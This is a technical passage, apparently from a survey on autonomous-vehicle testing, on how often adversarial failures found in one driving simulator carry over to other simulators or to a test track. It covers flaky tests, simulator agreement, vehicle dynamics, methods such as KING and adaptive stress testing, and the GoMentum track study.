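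Most of the lost violations (106) disappeared because the encounter was no longer critical, and 45 disappeared because PeVi now detected the pedestrian. This suggests motion mattered more than detection, although a change of sensor could also have made an encounter non-critical, because the time to collision comes from the simulated sensors. Borg and colleagues could not separate these causes, and the difference between the two directions remains unexplained. PreScan's scenarios weren't marginal in PreScan, where 99% of them ended in a collision, compared with 86% for Pro-SiVIC's.

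The researchers also used decision trees to look for conditions that predicted violations. Only high car speed did so in both simulators. At 72 km/h (20 m/s) or more, every scenario found in either simulator was a violation. The main predictors were the pedestrian's direction and speed in Pro-SiVIC and the car's speed in PreScan.

Despite this shared weakness, most of the fast violations found in PreScan did not repeat in Pro-SiVIC. In PreScan, 181 violations involved a car travelling faster than about 19 m/s. Only 78 PreScan violations repeated at any speed, so at least 103 of the fast ones did not. Small timing errors may partly explain this, because they displace a fast car more than a slow one. A tester may do better to carry over the general finding that PeVi has trouble at high speed and search for new examples in the target simulator.

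The smallest distance between the pedestrian and PeVi's monitored area was the most consistent measure of danger across the simulators, differing by no more than about a metre in roughly 87% of replays. The time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios. PeVi records four seconds when the sensor finds no pedestrian, so a single missed detection can produce a difference that large. Borg and colleagues recommend failure criteria that depend as little as possible on the simulator's sensors.

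### A simple simulator and a detailed one

PeVi only gave warnings, whereas the complete driving systems tested in *SimFusion* controlled the car. Autoware Mini faced a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in, first in a simple simulator and then in CARLA. The simple simulator supplied ground truth and used a bicycle model of the car's motion, while CARLA supplied LiDAR data and used more detailed physics. FrenetiX, a motion planner, drove on a busy highway in the simple two-dimensional simulator CommonRoad and in BeamNG.

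Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both the simple and the detailed simulator. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but mostly because the system passed in both. Only 1.7% of scenarios, or about ten, failed in both. The verdicts differed in at least 21.5% of scenarios, so at most about 7% of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator failed in both. Overall agreement is a poor measure of transfer because the verdicts will agree almost all the time if almost nothing fails in either simulator.

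When the verdicts differed, the failure usually occurred in the detailed simulator. The researchers then searched for failures in each simulator separately, with the same time limit, and reran the simple simulator's failures in the detailed one. The table gives averages over six searches.

| Scenario | Tests in the simple simulator | Failures confirmed in the detailed one | Tests in the detailed simulator | Failures found there |
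|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 663 | 17 | 360 | 76 |
| Cut-in | 613 | 0 | 320 | 129 |
| Highway | 273 | 6 | 70 | 16 |

No cut-in failures from the simple simulator were confirmed in CARLA, though tests run in CARLA produced many. Differences in pace are unlikely to fully explain this, because the cut-in started when the ego vehicle was a set distance away. The paper doesn't give the number of failures before confirmation, so we can't tell whether the simple simulator produced failures that CARLA did not reproduce or produced none. Sensing and physics also changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

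### Unstable tests and repeated runs

Nondeterminism can make a test look as if it failed to transfer. Suppose a cut-in causes a crash in 60% of runs in both simulators. A tester who sees a crash in the source simulator and then runs the cut-in once in the target has a 40% chance of seeing no crash there.

Some simulated driving tests are "flaky", meaning that repeated runs can give different results, and reported rates vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1% to 5% of tests flaky, depending on the definition of failure. The causes in the CARLA study included bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical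 Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and concurrency, in which parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order.

The driving policy can also behave inconsistently. In *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), many failures of Baidu's Apollo driving system did not repeat exactly with identical inputs. The researchers attributed this mainly to Apollo rather than to the SVL simulator. They also noticed that the simulations slowed down after many tests, so a test's result might depend on when it was run.

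Variation between runs matters most in borderline cases. When Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco drove three lane-keeping systems ten times along each of 16 fairly easy roads, the cars' largest distance from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres between runs, and none strayed more than 2.2 metres, the threshold for failure. Variation of that size could turn a pass into a failure on a road where the car usually strays by two metres.

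Adversarial search makes the problem worse because it keeps the runs that happened to fail. Imagine a search that tries 1,000 cut-ins, each with a 10% chance of a crash that depends only on random timing. About 100 of them crash. If the tester repeats those 100 in another simulator that behaves identically, about ten crash again, and it looks as if 90% failed to transfer. Repeating them in the source would also have given about ten. The source reruns are the fair comparison, and a better procedure starts with them:

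1. Set aside the run in which the search found the failure, then repeat the case many times in the source.
2. Repeat it equally often in the target. Alternate between the two if possible, so that a gradual slowdown affects both.
3. Run the same scene without the adversary, equally often in each simulator.
4. Compare the adversary's effect on the failure probability in the two simulators.

If $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the shares of source and target runs that fail with the adversary, and $b_S$ and $b_T$ are the shares that fail without it, the change in its effect is

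$$\Delta = (p_T - b_T) - (p_S - b_S)$$

A value near zero means the adversary is about as harmful in both simulators, and a clearly negative value means it lost some of its effect.

Suppose the ego vehicle never crashes without the adversary, but crashes with it in 14 of 20 source runs and 11 of 20 target runs. Then $\Delta$ is −0.15, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.30, counting only the uncertainty from the runs with the adversary. The difference could easily be due to chance. Reducing that margin to 0.15 would take about 80 runs in each simulator. If the tester only needs an average over hundreds of scenarios, a few runs of each scenario may be enough. To calculate a transfer ratio as well, the tester needs to run a new search in the target and repeat the resulting failures in the same way.

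Borg and colleagues repeated their Pro-SiVIC runs, but they used the repeats to choose the most frequent result. A scenario that gave that result in 11 of 20 runs would look the same as one that gave it in all 20. They describe no repeats for PreScan. Some of the changed verdicts in their replication could therefore come from variation between runs rather than a difference between the simulators.

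### Keeping only the failures that several simulators reproduce

A failure in one simulator might be an error in that simulator, so one safeguard is to keep only the failures that also occur in another. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) called a pair of simulators used this way "digital siblings" in *Two is Better Than One*. They used BeamNG and Udacity to predict failures in Donkey, which served as a digital twin (a simulation of one particular vehicle) of a 1:16-scale electric car.

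The test covered three lane-keeping networks, each trained once on simulator images and once on images altered to look real. There was no other traffic, and the difficulty came from the road's shape. The researchers generated roads in each simulator, ran them in the other, and grouped them by the number of turns and the sharpest curve. For each group, they multiplied the failure probabilities in the two simulators. A group with an 80% failure probability in both scored 64%, and a group with no failures in one scored zero, however many it had in the other.

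This worked as intended for one group of roads with three turns. The car failed on them in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so the combined score was zero, and there were no failures in the digital twin either. In four of six cases, the combined score correlated better with failures in the twin than either simulator alone did, but the gains were modest. For the Dave-2 network trained on simulator images, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. For the Epoch network trained on realistic images, it was 0.45, lower than for BeamNG (0.47) or Udacity (0.52).

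The siblings method searches in each simulator separately, so it can spend much of its time on failures that the other simulator won't reproduce. MultiSim, by Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, runs every road in both simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car strays far, and by a similar distance, in both. The researchers then reran each failure in a sample five times in a third simulator and counted it as valid only if the car failed every time.

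On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. However, a failure found in a single simulator had to repeat in two others to count as valid, while MultiSim's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to repeat in only one more. If each additional simulator confirmed 70% of failures, 49% of those from a single simulator would pass both checks. The extra check could therefore explain almost all of the gap between 70% and 47%. MultiSim also didn't consistently find more valid failures in the same time. For DAVE-2, one of the lane-keeping networks, searching in BeamNG or Udacity alone found significantly more than searching in both together.

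The best pair of simulators depended on the system under test. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for DAVE-2 but about 26% were for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the first pair is better at exposing control errors, because the two simulators use different physics models, and that the second is better at exposing perception errors, because the two simulators produce different images. If so, a tester would need some idea of how a system fails before choosing simulators.

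A strict rule also discards real failures that don't happen on every run. A car that fails on a road in 80% of runs has only a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the rule would usually reject that road, even though few developers would accept a car that failed there so often.

The more serious drawback is that the tester discards a real failure if one of the simulators cannot represent its cause. Suppose a policy hits a pedestrian because it does not recognise her in the LiDAR data. A simulator that supplies her exact position cannot reproduce that failure. *SimFusion* gives an idea of how common such losses could be. It took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed. Some of those failures may be errors in the detailed simulators, but a rule that requires agreement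 would have removed them all without anyone checking.

Sorokin and colleagues avoid this rule by treating the detailed simulator as the reference. They trained a classifier on the paired runs to predict, from the scenario parameters, whether the two simulators would agree. Their method, SimFusion, uses the simple simulator only when the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, and otherwise runs the detailed one. In the same search time, it found on average 2.1 times as many failures in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator. Choosing the simulator at random also did fairly well. The classifier's advantage over random choice was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. SimFusion speeds up the search, but the tester has to accept failures caused by the detailed simulator's errors along with real ones.

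Agreement is also weaker evidence when the simulators have a lot in common. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, whereas BeamNG models how they deform. An error in the shared software could cause the same false failure in both Udacity and Donkey.

It therefore makes sense to first examine the failures that occur in both simulators, and to keep the rest. If a failure occurs in only one, the tester can check whether the adversary moved the same way in both, whether the failure repeats in the original simulator, and whether the other simulator includes the sensor or physical effect involved. If a failure depends on LiDAR, the tester should try it in a second simulator with LiDAR before dismissing it.

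### Learned adversaries in a new simulator

All of these tests reused roads or scenario parameters from one simulator in another. No published study appears to have trained a traffic adversary by reinforcement learning in one simulator and then tested it unchanged in another.

The closest study, *Purpose in the Machine* (Chen, Carley and colleagues, 2023), compares CityFlow and SUMO, two traffic simulators that researchers often use for reinforcement learning. In controlled experiments that varied driver behaviour and simulation size, every measure assessed differed significantly between the simulators, including those that matter for training. A program would therefore learn from somewhat different experience in each simulator. The study did not test whether an adversary trained in one simulator would still cause crashes in the other.

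Either result is plausible. A reactive adversary can adjust its timing, so it could compensate for some porting errors that would ruin a recording.

On the other hand, a learned adversary is vulnerable to errors that don't affect a recording, because all its inputs must mean the same thing in both simulators. Suppose it learned to cut in when the gap between bumpers was ten metres, but the new simulator reports the distance between the cars' centres. If the cars are 4.5 metres long, it would cut in when the real gap was only 5.5 metres. That might cause more crashes, and the tester could mistake the measurement error for excellent transfer. The adversary must also make decisions at the same interval, since one that learned to act ten times a second may behave differently at twenty.

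A direct experiment would train several adversaries in the source simulator, stop their learning, and run them many times against the same policy in the target. To calculate the transfer ratio, the tester would also need runs in the target without an adversary and with adversaries trained there. The tester could also replay recordings of the source adversaries in the target. If the live adversaries caused more avoidable collisions than their recordings, their ability to react would have helped them transfer.

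## How vehicle dynamics change the outcome

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin and colleagues compared simple and detailed simulators that differed in both sensing and physics. Physics alone can change a test result, because two cars that receive the same brake command at the same moment may need different distances to stop.

### The kinematic bicycle model

Many searches for adversarial behaviour, including AdvSim's, move vehicles with the kinematic bicycle model, which has one wheel per axle and steers only the front one. In *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020), the equations are

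$$\dot{x} = v\cos(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin(\psi+\beta), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right)$$

The inputs are the acceleration $a$ and the angle of the front wheel, $\delta$. The car's centre of mass is at $(x, y)$, its heading is $\psi$ and its speed is $v$. The distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles are $l_f$ and $l_r$, and $\beta$ is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. At each step, the simulator multiplies the rates of change by the step length and adds the results to the current values.

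No mass or force appears in these equations. As *The Hybrid Extended Bicycle* (2023) notes, the model neglects wheel slip and the pitching and rolling of the body. A real car differs from it in several ways:

- Tyres slip sideways in a bend, so the car doesn't go exactly where its wheels point.
- Braking shifts load to the front tyres and cornering shifts it to the outer ones, which changes the grip of each tyre.
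- Brake force takes time to build up, whereas the model reaches the commanded deceleration at once.
- The steering and brakes respond to a command after a delay.
- A downhill slope reduces braking. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety*, allow for this by using $\dot{v} = a - g\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the slope angle and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

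According to *Data-Driven Modeling and Correction of Vehicle Dynamics* (2025), the bicycle model without slip suits low-speed manoeuvres such as parking. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives a limit for faster driving, based on a comparison with a much more detailed model on curves. The bicycle model is valid while sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. On a dry road with $\mu = 1$, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so a car at 15 m/s exceeds it on any curve with a radius under 46 metres. On a wet road with $\mu = 0.5$, that radius rises to 92 metres.

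The equations still produce a path beyond this limit. Suppose a car has 2.8 metres between its axles, travels at 15 m/s and turns its front wheels by 10 degrees. In the model, it drives around a circle with a 16-metre radius, at a sideways acceleration of 14 m/s². Ordinary road tyres would lose their grip well below that acceleration.

### Errors in the adversary and errors in the ego vehicle

A simplified model can produce a false crash by letting the adversary move in a way no car could. Suppose an adversary moves 3.5 metres sideways into the ego vehicle's lane in one second, starting and finishing with no sideways speed. Its sideways acceleration must reach at least 14 m/s². If the manoeuvre takes 1.5 seconds, the minimum is 6.2 m/s², which is possible on a dry road but not on the wet road described above.

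Whether a detailed simulator exposes the error depends on what the tester carries over. If the tester replays recorded positions, the simulator may simply place the adversary at each one, without calculating any tyre forces. The impossible cut-in then happens again, and the crash looks confirmed. If the tester replays steering and throttle commands instead, the adversary slides wide and may miss. A simple check before either replay is to confirm that the combined acceleration stays within the available grip:

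$$\sqrt{a_{\text{along}}^2 + a_{\text{across}}^2} \le \mu g$$

Simulating the ego vehicle with brakes that act instantly can hide failures, while a low braking limit, such as the 6 m/s² in Zhu and colleagues' simulation, can create false ones. To find out which vehicle's physics changed the result, the tester can run the scenario with all four combinations of simple and detailed physics for the two vehicles. If the crash disappears whenever the adversary has detailed physics, the adversary's motion was probably unrealistic. If it disappears only when the ego vehicle has detailed physics, the simple model probably underestimated what the ego vehicle could do.

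### One policy in four cars

Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when an adversary blocks its lane 24 metres ahead. The driving policy commands full braking and doesn't steer. If the car starts to slow after $t$ seconds and then brakes at $a$ m/s², its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If $d$ is greater than the available distance $D$, the car hits the adversary at a speed of $\sqrt{v^2 - 2a(D - vt)}$.

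| Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 21.6 m | Stops with 2.4 m to spare |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 26.3 m | Hits at 5.2 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 8 m/s² | 24.6 m | Hits at 3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | Rises steadily to 8 m/s² over 0.4 s | 24.5 m | Hits at 2.9 m/s |

The policy gives the same command at the same moment in every row, so only the car differs. In the last row, brake build-up has almost the same effect as an extra delay of 0.2 seconds.

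Mass can matter too. If the brakes rather than the tyres limit the braking force, a 1,500 kg car that brakes at 8 m/s² slows at only 6.7 m/s² when carrying 300 kg of passengers and luggage. It then needs 24.4 metres to stop and hits the adversary. If the tyres are the limit, extra mass makes little difference, because grip rises roughly in proportion to weight.

Impact speed is a poor guide to how close the car came to stopping. In the third row, the car hits at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), although it needed only another 0.6 metres to stop. A crash that looks serious can therefore depend on small details of the brakes.

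### Ranking failures by their margin

The failure margin is how much a property of the vehicle must change to prevent the crash. The car that brakes at 6 m/s² would have stopped in time at 6.8 m/s², so its margin is 0.8 m/s². This margin is narrow because many cars can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road.

Most scenarios have no such formula, but a tester can find the margin by running the scenario repeatedly. If the car crashes at 6 m/s² and stops safely at 10 m/s², the tester tries 8 m/s², then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five such runs narrow the range to 0.125 m/s². The method assumes that stronger braking always helps, which may not hold in dense traffic, where a car that stops sooner can be hit from behind.

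Properties can also change together, so the tester should run the narrowest failures over a grid of values. For the blocked lane, the distance to spare in metres is:

| Braking | 0.5 s delay | 0.6 s delay | 0.7 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | −2.3 | −3.8 | −5.3 |
| 7 m/s² | 0.4 | −1.1 | −2.6 |
| 8 m/s² | 2.4 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 9 m/s² | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The car crashes in six of the twelve combinations. A tester who had tried only one of them could have reported either verdict.

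Now suppose the lane is blocked 40 metres ahead, and the policy takes two seconds to start braking. The car crashes in all twelve combinations, because it needs 42.5 metres to stop even with the best brakes in the table and no extra delay. These crashes are much better evidence of a fault in the policy, because a reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs at most 33 metres, even with the weakest brakes and an extra 0.2-second delay.

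Unavoidable crashes have the widest margins, so a wide margin alone doesn't make a failure useful. If the lane is blocked 16 metres ahead, both the first policy and the reference driver crash in every combination. The most useful failures are those in which the policy crashes even in the best plausible car and the reference driver avoids the crash even in the worst.

In a full simulator, the tester would vary tyre friction, mass and actuator delay over the ranges expected for the real vehicle. The adversary's physics should stay fixed, since otherwise its path may change too. Each setting also needs a run without the adversary, because the tested vehicle may slide off a slippery road regardless of traffic.

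### Experiments that change the vehicle

Zhang and colleagues come closest to this kind of retest. They simulated a rear-end collision on a steep downhill road in CARLA, which uses the PhysX physics engine, and then changed one property of the following car at a time. With the original settings, the following car hit the car in front at 4.81 m/s. Lowering CARLA's tyre-friction setting from 5 to 2 raised the impact speed to 5.63 m/s. When they instead reduced the following car's mass from 1,630 to 1,200 kg and kept the braking command the same, it stopped 1.47 metres short of the car in front.

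Changing the mass was therefore enough to reverse the outcome. But a simple controller drove the car, and the researchers wrote the encounter by hand, so the result doesn't show how often failures found by an adversarial search would disappear. They also report only one outcome for each setting.

In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026, first published in 2024), Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues compared simulations with a real lap of the Monza circuit, which an autonomous race car had driven at up to 267 km/h. They gave the same control software the same target path in simulation, varied the vehicle model, and ran each version 30 times. They then compared the car's largest sideways distance from the path with the real value.

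The most detailed model was off by about 0.1 metres on average. Leaving out load transfer raised the error to about 0.2 metres, and merging the left and right wheels or changing the tyre model produced errors of 0.3 to 0.4 metres. All but one of the models tended to put the car closer to its path than the real car had been. Errors of this size could turn a collision into a near miss if an adversary leaves only a narrow gap.

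Even the simplest of these models included tyre slip, so the kinematic bicycle model would probably have done worse at racing speeds. A road car in a cut-in is a much less extreme case. Sagmeister and colleagues also tested lower speeds and found that most errors shrank as cornering became gentler, but the errors from omitting actuator delay or merging the wheels did not.

Near the limit of grip, the tyre settings mattered more than the complexity of the model. Reducing grip by 10% changed the results more than 18 times as much as any simplification did when measured by squared difference in position, or about four times as much in metres. For emergency manoeuvres, a tester may therefore learn more by varying friction in a moderately detailed model than by running a very detailed one with a single guess at the tyre settings.

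A retest under changed conditions is useful only if the simulator responds properly to them. *VehDyn* (2026) tested driving world models, which are learned models that generate driving scenes. Some produced feasible motion that didn't respond to the conditions they were given, while others responded to the conditions but produced infeasible motion.

### KING: searching through the bicycle model

The bicycle model is fast, so a tester can use it to search for failures and then check them in a detailed simulator. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, also used its equations to guide the search. The equations are differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in steering or throttle at one moment affects a vehicle's later positions. The method works as follows:

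1. Place one, two or four adversaries on ordinary routes near the ego vehicle, and simulate 20 seconds with the driving policy reacting throughout.
2. Calculate a cost that falls as the nearest adversary gets closer to the ego vehicle, and rises if adversaries approach one another or leave the road.
3. Trace the cost back through the bicycle equations to each adversary's steering and throttle, and adjust them to lower it.
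4. Repeat until the ego vehicle crashes or the time limit of 180 seconds runs out.

The third step ignores how the ego vehicle's policy would respond to the change, which saves a lot of computation. The next simulation does include that response. KING found collisions in 82.5% of 240 scenarios, compared with 68.3% for the best method that didn't use gradients. A version that also computed gradients through the driving policy reached 75.8% in the same time.

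Hanselmann and colleagues ran the main tests on a planner that received ground truth. They also attacked TransFuser, a policy that uses camera and LiDAR data, and caused collisions in at least 80% of the scenarios. CARLA supplied the maps and TransFuser's sensor data, but the bicycle model still moved every vehicle, including the ego vehicle. The study therefore doesn't show what share of the collisions would still happen under CARLA's own physics.

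The mismatch may be small, because the bicycle model's parameters came from earlier work that had fitted them to CARLA's default car (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Material for KING*). However, the rule-based expert used to judge whether a crash was avoidable also drove in the bicycle simulation. It failed to find a safe path in around 20% of scenarios, and detailed physics could raise or lower that figure.

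Fine-tuning on KING's scenarios also reduced collisions under CARLA's physics, which is indirect evidence that the scenarios exploit more than errors in the bicycle model. The researchers fine-tuned the ground-truth planner on a mixture of ordinary driving and the expert's solutions to KING's scenarios. On a separate set of busy junctions in CARLA, the planner's collision rate fell from 17.5% to 8.1%. After fine-tuning on ordinary driving alone, the rate was 19.5%, which suggests that the improvement came from the KING scenarios.

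Many of the individual crashes may still have been fragile. KING stops searching at the first collision, so many of the crashes it finds probably have narrow margins. When the researchers fine-tuned the planner on ordinary driving alone, its collision rate on a held-out set of KING's scenarios fell from 100% to 57%. They point out that the adversaries' paths were fixed by then, so a different driving style could be enough to avoid some of the crashes. A small change in the car's brakes might also prevent some. A search could continue past the first collision until the crash persists across a range of vehicles, as long as a reference driver could still avoid it.

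### Adaptive stress testing and the backward algorithm

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, did continue the search in the more detailed simulator. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure, not just any failure. At each step, the adversary's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the ego vehicle has failed} \\ \log P(a \mid s) & \text{if it has not failed and time remains} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \end{cases}$$

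where $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. Unlikely actions cost more, and adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The sequence with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable one that ends in failure.

The researchers first ran this search in a simulator that needs little computation, then used the backward algorithm to adapt the failure to one that needs more. The algorithm starts the second simulator ten steps before the end of the failure found in the first, where a crash should be easy to find. Once it finds one, it moves the starting point four steps earlier and trains again, repeating this until it can cause a crash from the beginning. If training reaches its limit without a crash, the algorithm also tries an earlier starting point. After five such moves in a row without a crash, it rejects the original failure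 as false.

The test scenario was a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The table shows how many steps each search needed to find a failure.

| Cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, from scratch | Expensive steps, backward algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times fewer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 |
| Positions, speeds and other values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 |
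| No filter to smooth noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 |
| Much simpler sensing | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 |

The backward algorithm cut the number of high-fidelity simulation steps by 56% to 95%. Reusing the neural network from the low-fidelity search saved even more steps in the first three cases, but Koren and colleagues say it sometimes failed completely in other trials.

Whether the method saves time overall depends on how long the fast steps take. In the third row, 112,000 fast steps replaced 26,200 slow ones, so a fast step must take less than about a quarter as long as a slow one. *SimFusion*'s simple simulators ran a test only 1.8 to 4 times faster than its detailed ones, and at those speeds the search in the third row would have saved no time.

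The researchers call the second row their "dynamics" case, but rounding numbers is very different from changing tyres or brakes. Their final test is more relevant, because it moved from a simulator that needs less computation to NVIDIA's DriveSim, which has detailed vehicle dynamics. The backward algorithm took 4,060 steps and ten hours to find a failure there. At that rate, a search that needed 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours. They didn't run such a search in DriveSim, so the time saved is unknown.

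None of these results measures transfer in the strict sense, because the adversary trains again in the target simulator. A success shows that the low-fidelity failure was a useful starting point, but the final crash may be quite different. To measure how often failures transfer, Koren and colleagues would have needed to replay many low-fidelity failures unchanged in the target simulator and count the crashes.

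### How many cheap failures survive?

In Sorokin and colleagues' paired runs, between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other, depending on the driving system and the direction of the comparison, so about three-quarters or more did not repeat. This gives only some idea of how much vehicle dynamics matter, because the simulators differed in more than physics. It is also unclear which direction each figure describes, because the paper's text and a footnote disagree about which simulator reported more failures.

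Few of the failures carried over between the simulators, but by using both, SimFusion found its extra failures with 31% fewer detailed runs than a search in the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the paired runs to train its classifier took 7.4 hours for Autoware. Including this time, spread over six searches, raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

A tester who checks only the failures found in a low-fidelity simulator can miss others, as the cut-ins in *SimFusion* showed. Koren and colleagues acknowledge this, but hope that most failures in a high-fidelity simulator have a low-fidelity counterpart. A tester can miss fewer by also rerunning the scenarios that the car passed most narrowly in the low-fidelity simulator. In the blocked-lane example, the first car stopped with 2.4 metres to spare, and an extra 0.2 seconds of delay was enough to make it crash.

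## Reproducing simulated failures on a test track

On a test track the brakes, tyres and sensors are real, so the tester no longer has to guess their properties. But the adversary is a physical machine that somebody has to start at the right moment and steer. An error in its motion can cause or prevent a crash, just as a simulator error can.

### Staging the adversary

The adversary is usually a soft dummy on a low platform, because the ego vehicle may hit it. Mobility Engineering's *Soft Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a dummy car made of foam panels under a photo-realistic vinyl skin. In a collision, the panels separate and the ego vehicle drives over the platform. Electric motors drive the platform at up to 80 km/h. A faster platform, described in Design News' *Soft Car 360 More Forgiving Crash Target for ADAS Testing*, reaches 75 mph (about 120 km/h).

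Testers can reproduce a pedestrian's movement with simple equipment. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a motor and pulley to pull a small platform across a road in a straight line. The platform carried a jointed dummy designed to look like a real pedestrian to a car's sensors.

Positions are fairly easy to control and measure. Satellite positioning with a correction signal located Fremont and colleagues' test car to within about two centimetres. AB Dynamics (2020), a manufacturer of soft targets and driving robots, claims centimetre precision for scenarios with several moving vehicles and says it can run the identical tests in simulation. Even with precise paths, two tests would differ if the ego vehicle arrived at a different time.

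Timing is harder to reproduce. The tester needs a trigger, a rule for when the adversary starts to move. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) uses three kinds of trigger in one simulated junction scenario, and each responds differently when the ego vehicle drives more slowly than expected.

| Trigger | Rule | Effect of a slower ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
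| Timer | The adversary starts after a set time | The ego vehicle is too far back when the adversary starts |
| Distance | The adversary starts once the ego vehicle has travelled a set distance | The ego vehicle is in the right place, but may arrive late at the meeting point |
| Synchronisation point | The adversary tries to reach its own point as the ego vehicle reaches another | The two still meet, but the adversary moves differently than in the source |

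Fremont and colleagues wanted a distance trigger for the dummy, but their platform did not support one, and starting the dummy by hand at an estimated distance proved inaccurate. They switched to a timer, which the platform did not support either, so an operator started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand when it ran out. If the operator is 0.3 seconds late, a pedestrian dummy moving at 1 m/s is 30 centimetres behind schedule, while a dummy car travelling at 15 m/s is 4.5 metres behind. Manual starts therefore suit slow pedestrians much better than cut-ins.

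### Behaviours that are hard to stage

Speed is the most obvious limit. A car may not be able to hit the dummy safely at the platform's top speed, especially with people on board. Testers can slow everything down, but that shortens the stopping distance. The first car in the blocked-lane example needed 21.6 metres to stop from 15 m/s, but would need only 11.3 metres from 10 m/s. A policy that fails at the higher speed may therefore pass at the lower one without being any better at noticing the hazard.

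The equipment also restricts the shape and timing of the motion. Fremont and colleagues simulated only pedestrians who walk in a straight line, partly because their platform could reproduce that motion. They left out unsafe simulated cases with long start delays because the track equipment made them harder to stage.

Reactive adversaries need a live link to the ego vehicle, and any delay in that link makes them respond to out-of-date positions. Testers can avoid this by replaying the adversary's motion from a simulated run, but the scenario is then fixed and the adversary no longer reacts to the ego vehicle.

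Coordinated attacks are difficult to repeat because each adversary has its own timing error. If each of four platforms arrives within the required window in 80% of runs, and their errors are independent, all four do so in 41% of runs. KING's scenarios with four adversaries would therefore be far harder to stage than those with one.

These limits bias the results because testers reproduce only the failures that are slow, simple and safe enough to stage on a track. A high transfer rate among those failures does not show that the omitted ones would also transfer.

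### The GoMentum study

Fremont and colleagues tested version 3.5 of Baidu's Apollo driving system, from January 2019. Their experiment is now out of date, but it is still useful because they published the result of every track run.

They tested a 2018 Lincoln MKZ Hybrid with LiDAR and cameras at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They first scanned part of the site and rebuilt it in the LGSVL simulator, so that Apollo could drive on the same streets in both. In the test, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path, stops partway and then continues. She always walks at 1 m/s along the same line, and three numbers define the rest of her behaviour:

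- She starts 7 to 15 seconds after the beginning of the test.
- She walks 4 to 7 metres before she hesitates.
- She hesitates for 1 to 3 seconds.

The researchers sampled these values at random and simulated 1,294 cases. They called a case unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. About 26 cases (2%) were unsafe. They then chose seven cases for the track. Two were unsafe in simulation (F1 and F2), three were safe but had values close to those of unsafe cases (M1 to M3), and two were safe and surrounded by other safe cases (S1 and S2).

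Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and calibrate the equipment. The runs took another half day, at 10 to 15 minutes each. The table gives the minimum distance in metres for every run.

| Case | Simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
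| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in five of eight track runs (62.5%), and the safe ones stayed safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). In the one collision, the car braked, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy paused, and hit it.

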